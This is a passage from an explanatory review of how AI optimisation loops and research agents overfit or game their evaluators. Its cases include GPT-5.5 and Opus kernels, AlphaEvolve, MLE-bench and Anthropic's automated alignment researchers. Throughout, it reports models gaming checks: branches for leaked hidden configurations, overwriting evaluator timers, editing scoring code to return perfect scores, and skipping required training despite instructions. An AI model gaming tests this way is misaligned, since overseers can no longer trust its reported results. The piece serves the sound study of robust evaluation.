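Three of the twelve cryptographic task descriptions revealed the hidden configuration by mistake. The description for Kyber, the encryption standard, gave the modulus as 3329 or 8380417, although the tested configurations used only 3329. GPT-5.5 wrote separate fast code for each modulus, and its speedup was 3.92 on the tested configurations and 4.08 on the hidden one. Across the three tasks, four winning kernels had a dedicated branch for the disclosed configuration. All four are among the 37 wins that transferred, and excluding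 them leaves 33 of 53 (62%).

Gallego then ran new searches on these tasks, giving each model the original description in one run and a version that omitted the hidden configuration in another. Four of the nine kernels written from the original descriptions had a branch for the hidden configuration, and none of these branches appeared when the description omitted it. However, in a task on digital signatures, GPT-5.5 now wrote branches for several output widths, including the hidden width of 32 bytes. This width is standard, so the model could include it without being told. It tuned every branch, and the speedup carried over to the hidden width.

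Removing the disclosure hardly changed the number of kernels that passed the hidden test, which went from seven of nine to eight of nine. In the two hashing tasks, the same core calculation accounts for most of the computation in every configuration, so the special branches had been unnecessary. The results for Kyber were less consistent.

| Model | Hidden speedup with the disclosure | Hidden speedup without it |
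|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Wrong output | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 0.68 |

Gallego emphasises GPT-5.5's drop and concludes that the disclosure had been hiding a failure to generalise. But each cell had only one search, and the other two models moved in the opposite direction. The experiment is good evidence that the disclosure led models to write the special branches, though it doesn't show that disclosure makes kernels more likely to pass.

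### How stable the results are

The Kyber searches also show how much results can vary between runs. In the main experiment, Opus and Gemini worked from the same original description and both passed the hidden test, with speedups of 2.21 and 3.96. When they repeated the task under the same conditions, both failed.

Gallego repeated three of Opus's other searches. The sumcheck kernel again did well on the tested configuration (5.3) and poorly on the hidden one (0.89), but this time the cause was different: Opus had tuned the multiplication only for the tested modulus. A kernel that had transferred to the hidden configuration in the original search did so again. For carry-less multiplication, none of the ten new candidates beat the starting kernel, so the drop to 0.34 did not recur. Gallego concludes that the gap between tested and hidden performance comes from the task and the selection pressure,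 not from a lucky run. That is plausible for sumcheck, but only one of the two failures recurred, which is thin support for a general claim.

Measurement noise may explain some of the smaller losses. On the heat-flow task, neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 improved on the starting kernel, so both submitted it unchanged. Their hidden speedups should have been 1, but Gallego reports 0.86 and 0.82. Noise of that size could hide the small gains on the Ising task, where wins of 1.13 and 1.09 became 0.94 and 0.88. It can't explain the large reversals or the wrong outputs. The cryptographic tasks used a more careful timing method, and repeated scores varied by less than 1% on three of the four tasks that Gallego checked and by about 10% on the fourth.

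The explanations are less certain than the failures. A language model, Claude Fable 5, graded each case and had to point to the code responsible, and Gallego reviewed the grades. A second model graded 21 of the cases without seeing the first model's grades. It agreed on the exact category in 15 and on whether the kernel was gamed or benign in 18. One of the disagreements was over the carry-less multiplication kernel, which the second model classed as overfitting.

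All the experiments ran on one type of chip, the M1 Pro. With 53 wins, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 20% to 44%, and even that range assumes that searches on the same task are independent. The 30% failure rate is therefore a rough estimate, and other loops could do much better or worse.

### Six rules for held-out tests

Gallego draws six rules from these cases.

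1. Check that the task description does not reveal the hidden configuration. Three of the twelve cryptographic descriptions did, and at least one model took advantage each time.
2. Assume that a model can guess any value from a short public list. GPT-5.5 included the standard width of 32 bytes without a hint. Less obvious values work better: the hidden grids for the magnetism and fluid simulations had sides of 1,536 and 192, which exposed branches written for powers of two.
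3. Do not rely on instructions against gaming. The sumcheck description forbade building values such as *d* into the code as constants. Opus's kernel complied by reading *d* from its input, and then branched on it.
4. Know what each detector misses. A simple text search for branches that test a setting's value is cheap and finds the explicit cases. It can't find a table that overflows the registers or a constant that is wrong by 5.
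5. Measure speed on the hidden configuration as well as correctness. A correctness check alone would have caught only two of the 16 failures.
6. Report the cause of each failure along with the failure rate. The 30% includes two kernels that were only held back by the hardware, and leaves out four that passed with branches for a disclosed configuration.

These rules improve a hidden test, but one hidden configuration per task is still a small sample. On the sampling task, GPT-5.5 wrote dedicated routines for 8, 16, 24 and 32 dimensions, and 24 happened to be the hidden value. Its speedup of 18.6 at 24 dimensions is weak evidence of its speedup at 20, where the kernel would use slower general code. Several hidden configurations would give a better estimate of general performance and take a few more seconds of GPU time.

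### When tuning for one size is legitimate

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the Meta study that retested KernelBench, calls tuning for the tested sizes a legitimate optimisation. Its hidden tests therefore keep the input's shape but change its numbers, for example by reversing the sign of every number. This exposes a kernel by GPT-5.5 that was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero. The original test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the kernel checked for the tested shape and returned the input unchanged, for a reported speedup of 374 times. The same tests would probably accept GPT-5.5's Fourier kernel, which gives correct output and really is fast at the three tested sizes.

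The right standard depends on how people will use the kernel. A company that runs a language model with fixed dimensions may need a kernel for only one shape and can ignore how it performs on others. Gallego's task descriptions specified general kernels, so the neglected branches are a failure.

A kernel with tuned branches can still be general if somebody tests every branch. *CAKE* (2026) describes a system where agents write fast kernels for single shapes and then combine them, with an explicit fallback for the rest. The procedure fixes the range of valid shapes before tuning begins, so nobody can add convenient ones later. Its tests cover unseen inputs, extreme cases, gaps between branches and the fallback. A test of the fallback would have exposed the slow method in GPT-5.5's Fourier kernel and the wrong routine in Opus's sampling kernel.

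## AlphaEvolve and the code that trains Gemini

Google runs its own data centres, designs its own AI chips and trains its own language models, so it can test an optimised program on the work the program will do. Its research laboratory, Google DeepMind, introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025 and has used it in all three areas. A pair of Gemini models proposes changes to the programs, and one program they improved now helps to train later versions of Gemini.

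### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) keeps a population of programs, like the loops that Cheng and colleagues describe. An engineer supplies a complete program and marks the blocks of code that the search may change. These blocks can start out very crude, such as functions that always return the same number. Gemini 2.0 Flash proposes many edits quickly, while the slower but more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes better ideas. The database keeps a variety of earlier programs so that the search doesn't narrow to one idea too early.

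The engineer also writes the evaluator, which tests each new program in stages of increasing difficulty and stops if the program does poorly at any stage. Stopping early saves computation, since a full evaluation can take about 100 hours of computing time. But the early stages add another proxy, because the evaluator may reject a program that would do best on large inputs after a poor result on small ones.

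Feedback from earlier candidates clearly helps. In two mathematical tasks, the search did much worse when every prompt contained only the starting program.

### Four parts of Google's infrastructure

Novikov and colleagues report four uses of AlphaEvolve on Google's own computing systems.

| Component | Proxy score | Correctness check | Test on new inputs | Reported gain | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
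| Data-centre scheduling | Results in a simulator that replays past workloads | Candidates only rank machines that can run the job | Recent workloads not used in the search | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | Measurements agree with the simulator |
| Kernel for training Gemini | Running time on real chips | Candidates only choose tile sizes | Half of the collected input shapes | Kernel 23% faster, training time 1% shorter | In use, no separate measurement described |
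| Attention kernel | Running time in one configuration | Random inputs, then expert review | No other configuration described | Kernel 32% faster, surrounding steps 15% faster | No deployment reported |
| Chip circuit | Area and power use | Verification and review by chip designers | Not applicable | No figure | Part of an upcoming chip |

The scheduling result is the best confirmed. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines, and a machine wastes capacity if it runs out of memory while some of its processors are still free. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job. A machine's score is −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*), where *c* and *m* are the shares of its free processing capacity and free memory that the job would use, and a higher score is better. A machine scores −3 if the job would take half of both, but −5.8 if the job would take half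 of the processing capacity and only a tenth of the memory, because that would leave too much memory for the remaining processors.

This formula has no adjustable constants, so it could hardly store details of the workloads that guided the search. It also can't send a job to a machine that can't run it. A faulty simulator could still have distorted both the search and a simulated test on recent workloads, so the measurements after deployment are especially valuable. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the formula had been in production for more than a year. However, Novikov and colleagues do not explain how they separated its effects from those of other changes in Google's workloads.

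The kernel for training Gemini multiplies large matrices by splitting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the chip and the shapes of the matrices, and AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that picks a good size for any shape. Google collected realistic shapes from the kernel's users, then used half for the search and the other half for the test. These shapes are a better basis for generalisation than the three fixed configurations in Gallego's experiment, though Novikov and colleagues don't say how many there were. The candidates could not change the multiplication itself, so they could not skip the calculation as some of the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels did.

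Novikov and colleagues report the 23% as an average "across all kernels", so it may combine shapes from both halves. The figure is consistent with the 1% reduction in training time if the kernel accounts for about 5% of that time.

The attention kernel is a version of FlashAttention. AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had generated and already heavily optimised. It tuned the kernel for a single configuration, which is probably legitimate because Google runs the model that uses it at scale on GPUs. Experts confirmed that the final code is correct for all possible inputs. The gain applies to running a finished model rather than training one.

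AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in the TPU, Google's AI chip. Software used later in the design process found the same saving independently, so the finished chip might have been just as good without AlphaEvolve. A year later, in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean described a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs. He may have meant a different circuit, and he gave no figures for its benefit.

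These gains only slowly improve the systems that AlphaEvolve itself runs on. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and estimate that the feedback loop takes months. If ten successive improvements each cut training time by 1%, the total reduction would be less than 10%.

### When the score is exact

Some mathematical problems can be scored without error. The usual way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that, applied twice, needs 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers.

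The candidates in this case were programs that searched for ways to multiply matrices. Each program adjusted a table of coefficients until the table reproduced matrix multiplication. The evaluator recorded the smallest number of multiplications each program reached, and how often the program reached that number from different random starts.

A numerical search typically ends with coefficients such as 0.4998, which give almost the right answer. Accepting small errors would have been risky, because some approximate methods use fewer multiplications than any known exact method. The evaluator therefore rounded every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number, so that the result was either exactly right or wrong. Algebra can then confirm that the method works for all matrices, so no held-out test is needed.

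The score is exact only if the goal is the mathematical result itself. For someone who wants a faster program, the number of multiplications is another proxy, since it leaves out additions and the time needed to move data. Multiplying two complex numbers also takes at least three real multiplications, so this method would be a poor choice for matrices of real numbers. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, reports that an independent paper confirmed a 48-multiplication method with rational coefficients, which would remove the need for complex numbers.

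Lower bounds on Ramsey numbers can also be checked exactly. R(3,13) is the smallest number of guests that guarantees a party includes either three people who all know each other or 13 who are all strangers to each other. One example of a party of 60 with neither group proves that R(3,13) is at least 61, and a computer can check the whole example. In March 2026, Znews' *Google gây sốc* reported that AlphaEvolve had raised the lower bounds for five Ramsey numbers by one each, including R(3,13) from 60 to 61. Some of the old bounds had stood for 20 years.

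When an algorithm must work on every input, a formal proof can replace a finite check. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used teams of agents to improve quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. The agents proved their algorithms correct in Lean, according to Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026). Such proofs rule out wrong answers, but they don't show that the reported gain of up to 290 times was measured against a strong baseline.

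### Loopholes in 67 mathematical problems

Evaluators for mathematical problems can still have loopholes if they check a condition only approximately. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several, but it also exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of finding genuine solutions, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". The flaws included checking conditions only at selected points and relying on unreliable answers from cheap language models.

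Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at all of these points but falls to −1 halfway between them. A grid ten times as fine would catch this function but not cos(200πx).

One solution is to use only objects that a finite check can fully cover. In Georgiev and colleagues' autocorrelation problem, the goal is to find how low the peak of a function's convolution with itself can be. (A convolution multiplies one function by a reversed, shifted copy of another and adds up the products.) The function must be non-negative and have a fixed total. Earlier researchers had used step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of intervals. An evaluator can check every step, and if the intervals have equal length, the peak lies at one of a known set of points.

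The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a description of the earlier method, and it lowered the best known upper bound from 1.50992 to 1.5032. Damek Davis later tried a range of other optimisation methods and could not improve on that bound. His attempts are useful outside evidence of the result's quality, though they don't prove that no better function exists.

In other problems, the researchers used a high score only as a starting point for a proof. In one, they searched for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The three-dimensional version uses a space of *p*³ points, where *p* is a prime number, and they wanted a construction that works for infinitely many primes. An evaluator can't test every prime, so the researchers worked in several stages.

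1. AlphaEvolve proposed a program that builds a set for any given prime. The evaluator ran it on many large primes and averaged the sizes of the sets, scaled to make them comparable.
2. Deep Think, a reasoning system based on Gemini, derived a formula for the size and a proof. One construction has ¼*p*³ + ⅞*p*² − ⅛ points whenever *p* leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 4. For *p* = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points.
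3. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes.
4. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, turned the proof into one that Lean could check.

In four dimensions, there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, and the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof. The mathematicians had to check it by hand.

The score also has to balance accuracy with how well it guides the search. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, the researchers could have counted the cylinders in each valid arrangement. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster because it separated arrangements that nearly worked from those that were far off. However, this score is a proxy, so the final arrangement still needs an exact check.

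### Why less data can help

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes wrote more general programs when they showed it less data. To find a construction for every size *n*, they included the best earlier solutions in the prompt only for small values of *n*. They suggest that this encourages more fundamental ideas. This is probably because the model writing the programs can't copy solutions it hasn't been shown, or write special cases for them.

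They ran controlled comparisons of the number of parallel searches and the choice of language model, but not of the amount of data in the prompt. The finding therefore comes from experience, though it fits Cheng and colleagues' warning that very detailed feedback can encourage overfitting.

The researchers got better results when a single search covered many related problems, such as the same geometric question for different numbers of points and dimensions. Together, the two findings suggest showing the proposer few solutions but testing its programs on many cases.

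Testing on many cases doesn't entirely prevent overfitting either. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve reproduced a complicated construction from a published paper and then improved it slightly. Georgiev and colleagues attribute the improvement to small tricks that happen to work for small primes, so it probably wouldn't carry over to large ones.

### Google's guidance for evaluators

Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026, as Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. Google provides the language models, the database and the prompts, while customers must write the evaluator (Google Cloud, *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*). Customers also need a starting program that already works correctly (Google Cloud, *Overview of AlphaEvolve*). The evaluator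 can then check each candidate's correctness by comparing its output with that of the starting program.

Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* divides the evaluator into three tiers.

1. **Validation** checks the code for syntax errors and security problems without running it. A program that fails gets an enormous penalty and goes no further.
2. **Verification** runs the program and checks that its output is correct and that it respects the constraints.
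3. **Evaluation** measures the performance of correct programs, such as their speed or memory use.

Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends failing any incorrect program, however fast it is, and calls this hard gate the main defence against gaming. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, by contrast, recommends partial credit, such as a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four of five tests. It also suggests soft penalties even for strict constraints, because they help the search identify programs that are nearly correct.

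Partial credit for correctness defeats the gate if a customer adds it to the performance score. A correct program that doubles the speed would get 2 for speed and 1 for correctness, or 3. A program that skips most of the work, runs 100 times as fast and passes four of five tests would get 100.8. The customer can avoid this by measuring speed only for correct programs and giving all others a score of minus the share of tests they fail. A program that passes four of five tests then gets −0.2, which is better than the −1 for a program that passes none but worse than any correct program's score.

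Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* applies the same principle to a program that plays a game. The score is the number of matches won plus the share of available points multiplied by a weight, which must be below 1 so that points only break ties. With a weight of 5, a program that won three matches and 90% of the points would score 7.5 and beat one that won five matches and 40% of the points, which would score 7.

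Google Cloud also advises customers to use no more than three to five metrics. With many metrics, almost every program is better than the others at something, so the search loses direction.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* describes three risks. If the score is a weighted sum, the search may raise whichever part is easiest to raise and ignore the rest, so the customer should lower that part's weight. The search may also break a constraint because the gain exceeds the penalty, so the penalty should be much larger. It may also exploit the evaluator itself, for example through rounding errors or leaked test data. For this risk, Google Cloud advises fixing the random seeds, which determine the evaluator's random choices, and testing the winning programs on held-out data.

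Fixed seeds make scores repeatable, but they also give every candidate the same test cases, so the held-out test is essential. Yet Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* tells customers to put the best program from a search of up to several thousand candidates directly into their systems, without mentioning a held-out test at that step.

The guidance also recommends some simple checks, in which the evaluator scans the code for forbidden commands, confirms that nothing outside the marked blocks has changed, and runs each program twice to see whether the output is the same. A running time of a few microseconds suggests that the program is returning stored answers. These checks would catch some common tricks, but they would miss the kernel in Luo and colleagues' project that saved its output and returned it on later runs, because its output was the same every time.

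Google Cloud recommends hiding the scoring code from the language model as well. That offers limited protection, because later prompts still include detailed scores and error messages.

For qualities that only people can judge, Google Cloud advises against using a language model's ratings directly, because they are slow, noisy and easy to game. Instead, it suggests that customers fit a statistical model to an expert's choices between pairs of results, and use that model to score programs. The scores are consistent, but they may be wrong for programs very unlike those the expert saw, which is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

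### Newer results and outside checks

All of Google's production figures come from the company itself. Google DeepMind reported in May 2026 that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. The company also said that AlphaEvolve had cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage, and had helped find compiler improvements that reduced the storage space that software needs by nearly 9%. The announcement doesn't describe the evaluators or any held-out tests behind these figures, and Tech Jack Solutions reports that the Spanner figure could not be independently confirmed.

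Customer statements provide some outside evidence, though Google chose which to publish. The payments company Klarna told Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius that AlphaEvolve had doubled the training speed of one of its largest models and improved the model's quality, after testing nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Measurement noise could hardly explain a doubling of speed. It could more easily explain a small improvement in quality, because the highest-scoring of 6,000 equally good programs would on average appear about 3.7 standard errors better than it is.

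Oak Ridge National Laboratory has used AlphaEvolve to write GPU kernels for its Frontier supercomputer, and checks each candidate's numerical accuracy on that machine. The laboratory calls the work an encouraging first step but gives no speedup figure. The software company JetBrains reports performance gains of 15–20% in its programming tools, and its engineers still control the benchmark, review the code and decide what to release.

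## Research agents that improve models and training code

Research agents change the model itself, whereas AlphaEvolve made Gemini's training faster without changing what the training computes. The agents try a different design, different training examples or a different learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), then train a model and keep the change if the model does better. The evaluator has no existing program that gives the right answers for comparison, so it has to estimate how well each trained model will handle new data.

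### Validation scores and test scores

With 10,000 labelled photographs, an agent might train its models on 8,000 and compare them on another 1,000, called the validation set. The last 1,000 are the test set, a held-out test that nobody uses until the agent has chosen its final model. It is needed because selection on noise and adaptive reuse can both inflate the validation score.

MLE-bench tests research agents on 75 past Kaggle contests. An agent trains models on the contest data and wins a medal if its predictions on a hidden test set would have ranked high enough among the human entrants. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) used 22 of these contests to compare search methods, with 24 hours and one GPU per attempt.

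The researchers started from AIDE, a greedy agent that always works on the program with the highest validation score. They also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which spends some time on less explored programs, and an evolutionary search, which sometimes combines two programs from its population. With AIDE's original prompts, the search method made little difference. Better prompts raised the share of greedy attempts that won a medal from 39.8% to 45.5%, and tree search with the better prompts reached about 47%.

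AIDE's validation scores rose throughout the 24 hours, but its test results levelled off and then fell slightly. To measure the effect of this mismatch, Toledo and colleagues let the agents use test scores throughout the search, which no real contest would allow. This raised the medal rate by 9.4 percentage points for tree search, 12.4 for evolutionary search and 15 to 17 for the greedy methods.

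Changing only how the final program was chosen gave most of that gain. When the agents searched by validation score as usual but chose the final program by test score, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 points. The agents had often found a better program than the one they chose. Submitting the three programs with the best validation scores, and counting whichever did best on the test, improved performance by about 10%.

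The 9 to 13 points overstate what a better final choice could achieve, because the researchers picked and graded each winner on the same test set, and the best of many test scores is partly luck too. A fair estimate would need a test set that wasn't used to pick the winners.

### A fixed and hidden validation set

Many of the same researchers, most of them at Meta, later doubted that overfitting was the main problem. In the earlier experiments, each program computed and reported its own validation score, often on its own random split of the data. A program could get the highest score because its split was easy. Sometimes a bug produced a perfect score regardless of the data, and no correctly scored program could then beat it.

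Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, changed the evaluation as follows.

1. Before the search starts, the evaluator divides the labelled data once. Agents can train on 80%, and the evaluator keeps the labels of the rest.
2. When an agent submits a program, the evaluator runs it separately and returns only its score on one hidden tenth of the data. This score guides the search.
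3. After the search, the evaluator chooses the final program by its score on the other hidden tenth, which has played no part until then.

A fixed split makes comparisons more reliable, even if the validation set is no larger, because examples that are hard for both models lower both scores equally. Suppose one model classifies 80% of all photographs correctly and another 79%. If each has its own 1,000 validation photographs, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the worse model scores higher almost three times in ten. If both use the same 1,000, and one is right and the other wrong on only 5% of them, the standard error is 0.7 points and the worse model scores higher about 8% of the time.

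On 30 MLE-bench contests, agents using the new protocol would have beaten an average of 71.8% of the human entrants after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72, compared with 56.8% and 56.3% without it. In their text, Hambardzumyan and colleagues give gains of 13.0 and 18.4 points, slightly less than these results imply. With the protocol, the agents came within about 4 points of what they would have achieved if they had used the test scores to choose the final program.

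Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise, not memorised validation data, caused the earlier decline. Their best evidence is that the data used throughout the search was almost as good for choosing the final program as held-out data. It should have been much worse if the agents had fitted their programs to it. This agrees with results from ImageNet and Kaggle, where people reused large test sets for years with little harm.

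The experiment is less informative about what caused the noise, because the protocol simultaneously fixes the split, hides the labels and stops programs from reporting their own scores. Some of the improvement may therefore come from preventing gaming, which the researchers list among the causes of the original gap. They also expect that overfitting could still become a problem with more computing power.

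*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines more directly how much information about the validation set ends up in an agent's final strategy. A strategy that fits into a few words has little room for facts about individual examples. Gallego's method of counting bits can be used to calculate a limit on overfitting. Suppose a fixed program turns descriptions of 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, into finished models. That allows about 330 bits of choice. With 50,000 validation examples drawn at random, there is at most a 5% chance that any such description inflates an accuracy score by more than about 5 percentage points. A long description doesn't necessarily indicate overfitting, because the method it describes may simply be complicated.

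Harder hidden cases can also cause part of a gap, as in SpecBench. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering projects, compares the agents' gap with the gap for good reference solutions where these exist. In a task on designing concrete buildings, the agents' gap was 0.107 larger (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of the excess was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden cases.

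The benchmark also has seven tasks where practice scores were an especially poor guide to the best solution. In five of them, the agent's main failure was never testing its work on cases like the hidden ones. For example, one agent had to speed up MicroPython, a compact version of Python. It built shortcuts for individual practice programs instead of improving the core of the interpreter.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

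Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, released autoresearch, a very small search loop for training code, in March 2026. The agent edits a single file, which contains the design of a small language model and the code that trains it. Each experiment trains a model for five minutes on one GPU, not counting start-up time, and then measures how well it predicts validation text. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise reverts it. The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 a night.

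The score is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the validation text using the model's predictions. If the model always gives the correct next byte a probability of one half, the score is 1, and better predictions lower it. Counting bytes instead of tokens lets the agent change the model's vocabulary without distorting comparisons between scores.

The time limit is the most likely source of overfitting. It makes experiments comparable but favours whatever learns most in five minutes on a particular GPU. On a GPU with 24 GB of memory, an eight-layer model completed only 23 training steps and scored 1.972, while a four-layer model completed more than 2,200 steps and scored 1.141. A company training for weeks would want a far larger model. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this kind of regime change.

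Small gains may also be noise, because the loop normally runs each version only once. Overfitting to the validation text is less of a concern, since the agent gets only one number per experiment.

An agent could easily game the score. The function that measures prediction error is in a file the agent is not allowed to change, but the code that stops training and prints the score is in the file it edits. The agent could keep training past the stopping point or print a false score, and little apart from its instructions prevents this.

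The most relevant evidence on larger runs comes from Karpathy, who reported that about 20 changes found on a 12-layer model also improved a 24-layer one. Together, the changes cut the time needed to train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is a test of transfer because the loop had never scored the larger model. But a two-hour run is tiny compared with training a commercial model, and changes that help at one size can stop helping at another.

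*FML-bench* (2026) tests whether such a simple loop finds improvements that hold up on new data. It keeps the test data out of the search and compares six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks. Autoresearch's greedy method performed almost as well as the best tree search, and both did much better than the other four agents. The paper suggests that greedy search works well when improvements are common, and that broader search helps when they are rare.

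### Faster training without any training

RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems, includes a task that resembles real work on training code. An agent must speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model by training it further on new examples. The faster script must produce nearly the same weights (the model's numerical parameters) as the original. The evaluator adds up the differences between the two sets of weights and accepts a total below 5.3. The fastest valid solution gets the best score.

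The check should catch a careless shortcut, which would change many of the model's weights. But the agent could get the correct weights in advance and write a script that copies them into place. The script would pass the check perfectly and take almost no time to run.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that changed tests or scoring code, or found an existing solution, to raise their scores. Across RE-Bench, METR found gaming in 39 of 128 runs (30%). Agents gamed all 21 runs of the fine-tuning task, typically by computing the answer beforehand and storing it. They gamed 6 of 24 runs of a kernel task, for instance by overwriting the evaluator's timer. They also gamed 12 of 28 runs of a task to write a scaffold for programming problems, and some altered the evaluator so that it always returned a perfect score. Without the fine-tuning task, the overall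 rate would be 17%, so the 30% figure depends heavily on one evaluator that was easy to exploit.

An engineer could close this loophole by running the finished script on new training examples. The stored weights would then be wrong, and the evaluator could compute the correct ones after the agent had finished.

Instructions are a weaker safeguard. In a replication with OpenAI's o3 that used ten runs per prompt, the model skipped the training every time, even when told explicitly to train its own model. When the prompt warned that cheating would lead to disqualification, it skipped the training in three of the ten runs. The sample is small and a language model judged the runs, but the drop is large. A search that kept the fastest script would still pick one of the three that skipped training.

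The same problem occurs when agents are asked to improve a model rather than its training code. Agents asked to train a base model to do well on a benchmark have sometimes trained it on the test questions, or downloaded a model that someone else had already trained.

### Anthropic's 52-fold speedup

Anthropic runs a similar task each time it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

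According to a footnote, the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and readers should not take it for a speedup of real training. Anthropic considers the comparison between models more informative because the task stays the same. That is reasonable as long as every model achieved its speedup without gaming the measurement.

The article doesn't explain what the correctness checks compare, whether they include hidden inputs or settings, or whether anyone looked for gaming in the solutions. These details matter because, as METR's results show, a check of the final weights alone would accept a script that skips the training, and a better model might simply be better at finding such a trick.

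The article also doesn't break down the speedups by run, so a few extreme results could account for much of the average, as they did in Sakana's revised paper.

A 52-fold speedup is plausible if the starting code used 1% of the processor's peak arithmetic rate, because the new code would then use 52%. If the starting code used 5%, the new code would need 260%, which is impossible unless it does fewer calculations. Publishing the starting code's efficiency would let outsiders make the same rough check that the Stanford lab recommends for kernels.

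The figures are still good evidence that Claude has become much better at raising this score, but weaker evidence that it has become faster at training models by the same factor.

### Automated alignment researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which agents worked on a research problem instead of a given piece of code. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. Researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

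The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each had their own workspace, a shared forum and access to a server that scored their methods. They received deliberately vague starting directions and otherwise worked on their own.

The score was the performance gap recovered, which equals (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher). The ceiling is the strong model's result after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered three quarters of the gap.

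Anthropic used two small open models from the Qwen family, a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents then recovered 97% in another five days, using 800 hours of combined work at a cost of about $18,000. Because the agents had far more working time, the comparison shows what that spending can achieve but not whether agents are better researchers than humans.

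The agents also gamed the score in ways that Anthropic had not anticipated. The formula allows this because it measures only the student's final accuracy. An agent that found the right answers without using the teacher could get a perfect score and contribute nothing to the problem of weak supervision. Anthropic concludes that the main bottleneck in such research is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting.

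Anthropic acknowledges that the 97% result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models", and The Decoder reported in its headline that the result vanished in production. The agents may have tuned their methods to the two Qwen models, just as Gallego's kernels suited the tested configurations. Differences between Anthropic's training process and the small experiment could also explain the failure, so it doesn't prove overfitting.

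A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each problem, the agent looked for a training method that improved a model's scores on public safety benchmarks. The researchers also checked that the model largely kept its general abilities. Without that check, a model could get a perfect score on jailbreaks by refusing every request.

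Anthropic reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score. On deception, the agent submitted more than 150 attempts, and its best method scored 20% higher than the best proposal from 28 human safety researchers. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their proposals after seeing a score, so Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison.

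In the August study, the methods still worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised, in longer conversations run by an auditing tool called Petri to look for bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times the size of the original. These tests address the most obvious worry about picking the best of 150 attempts. However, the deception experiment used Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, and a model 4.7 times as large is still small. The study also chose failures that already had public benchmarks. It contrasts them with problems such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal, where researchers have no comparable score to give an agent.

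## The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites itself

A coding agent can edit the scaffold it runs on, and the changed agent can then make the next edit. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical version of such a program, the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of itself. It makes a rewrite only after finding a mathematical proof that the rewrite would serve its goal better than carrying on unchanged.

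### From proof to benchmark

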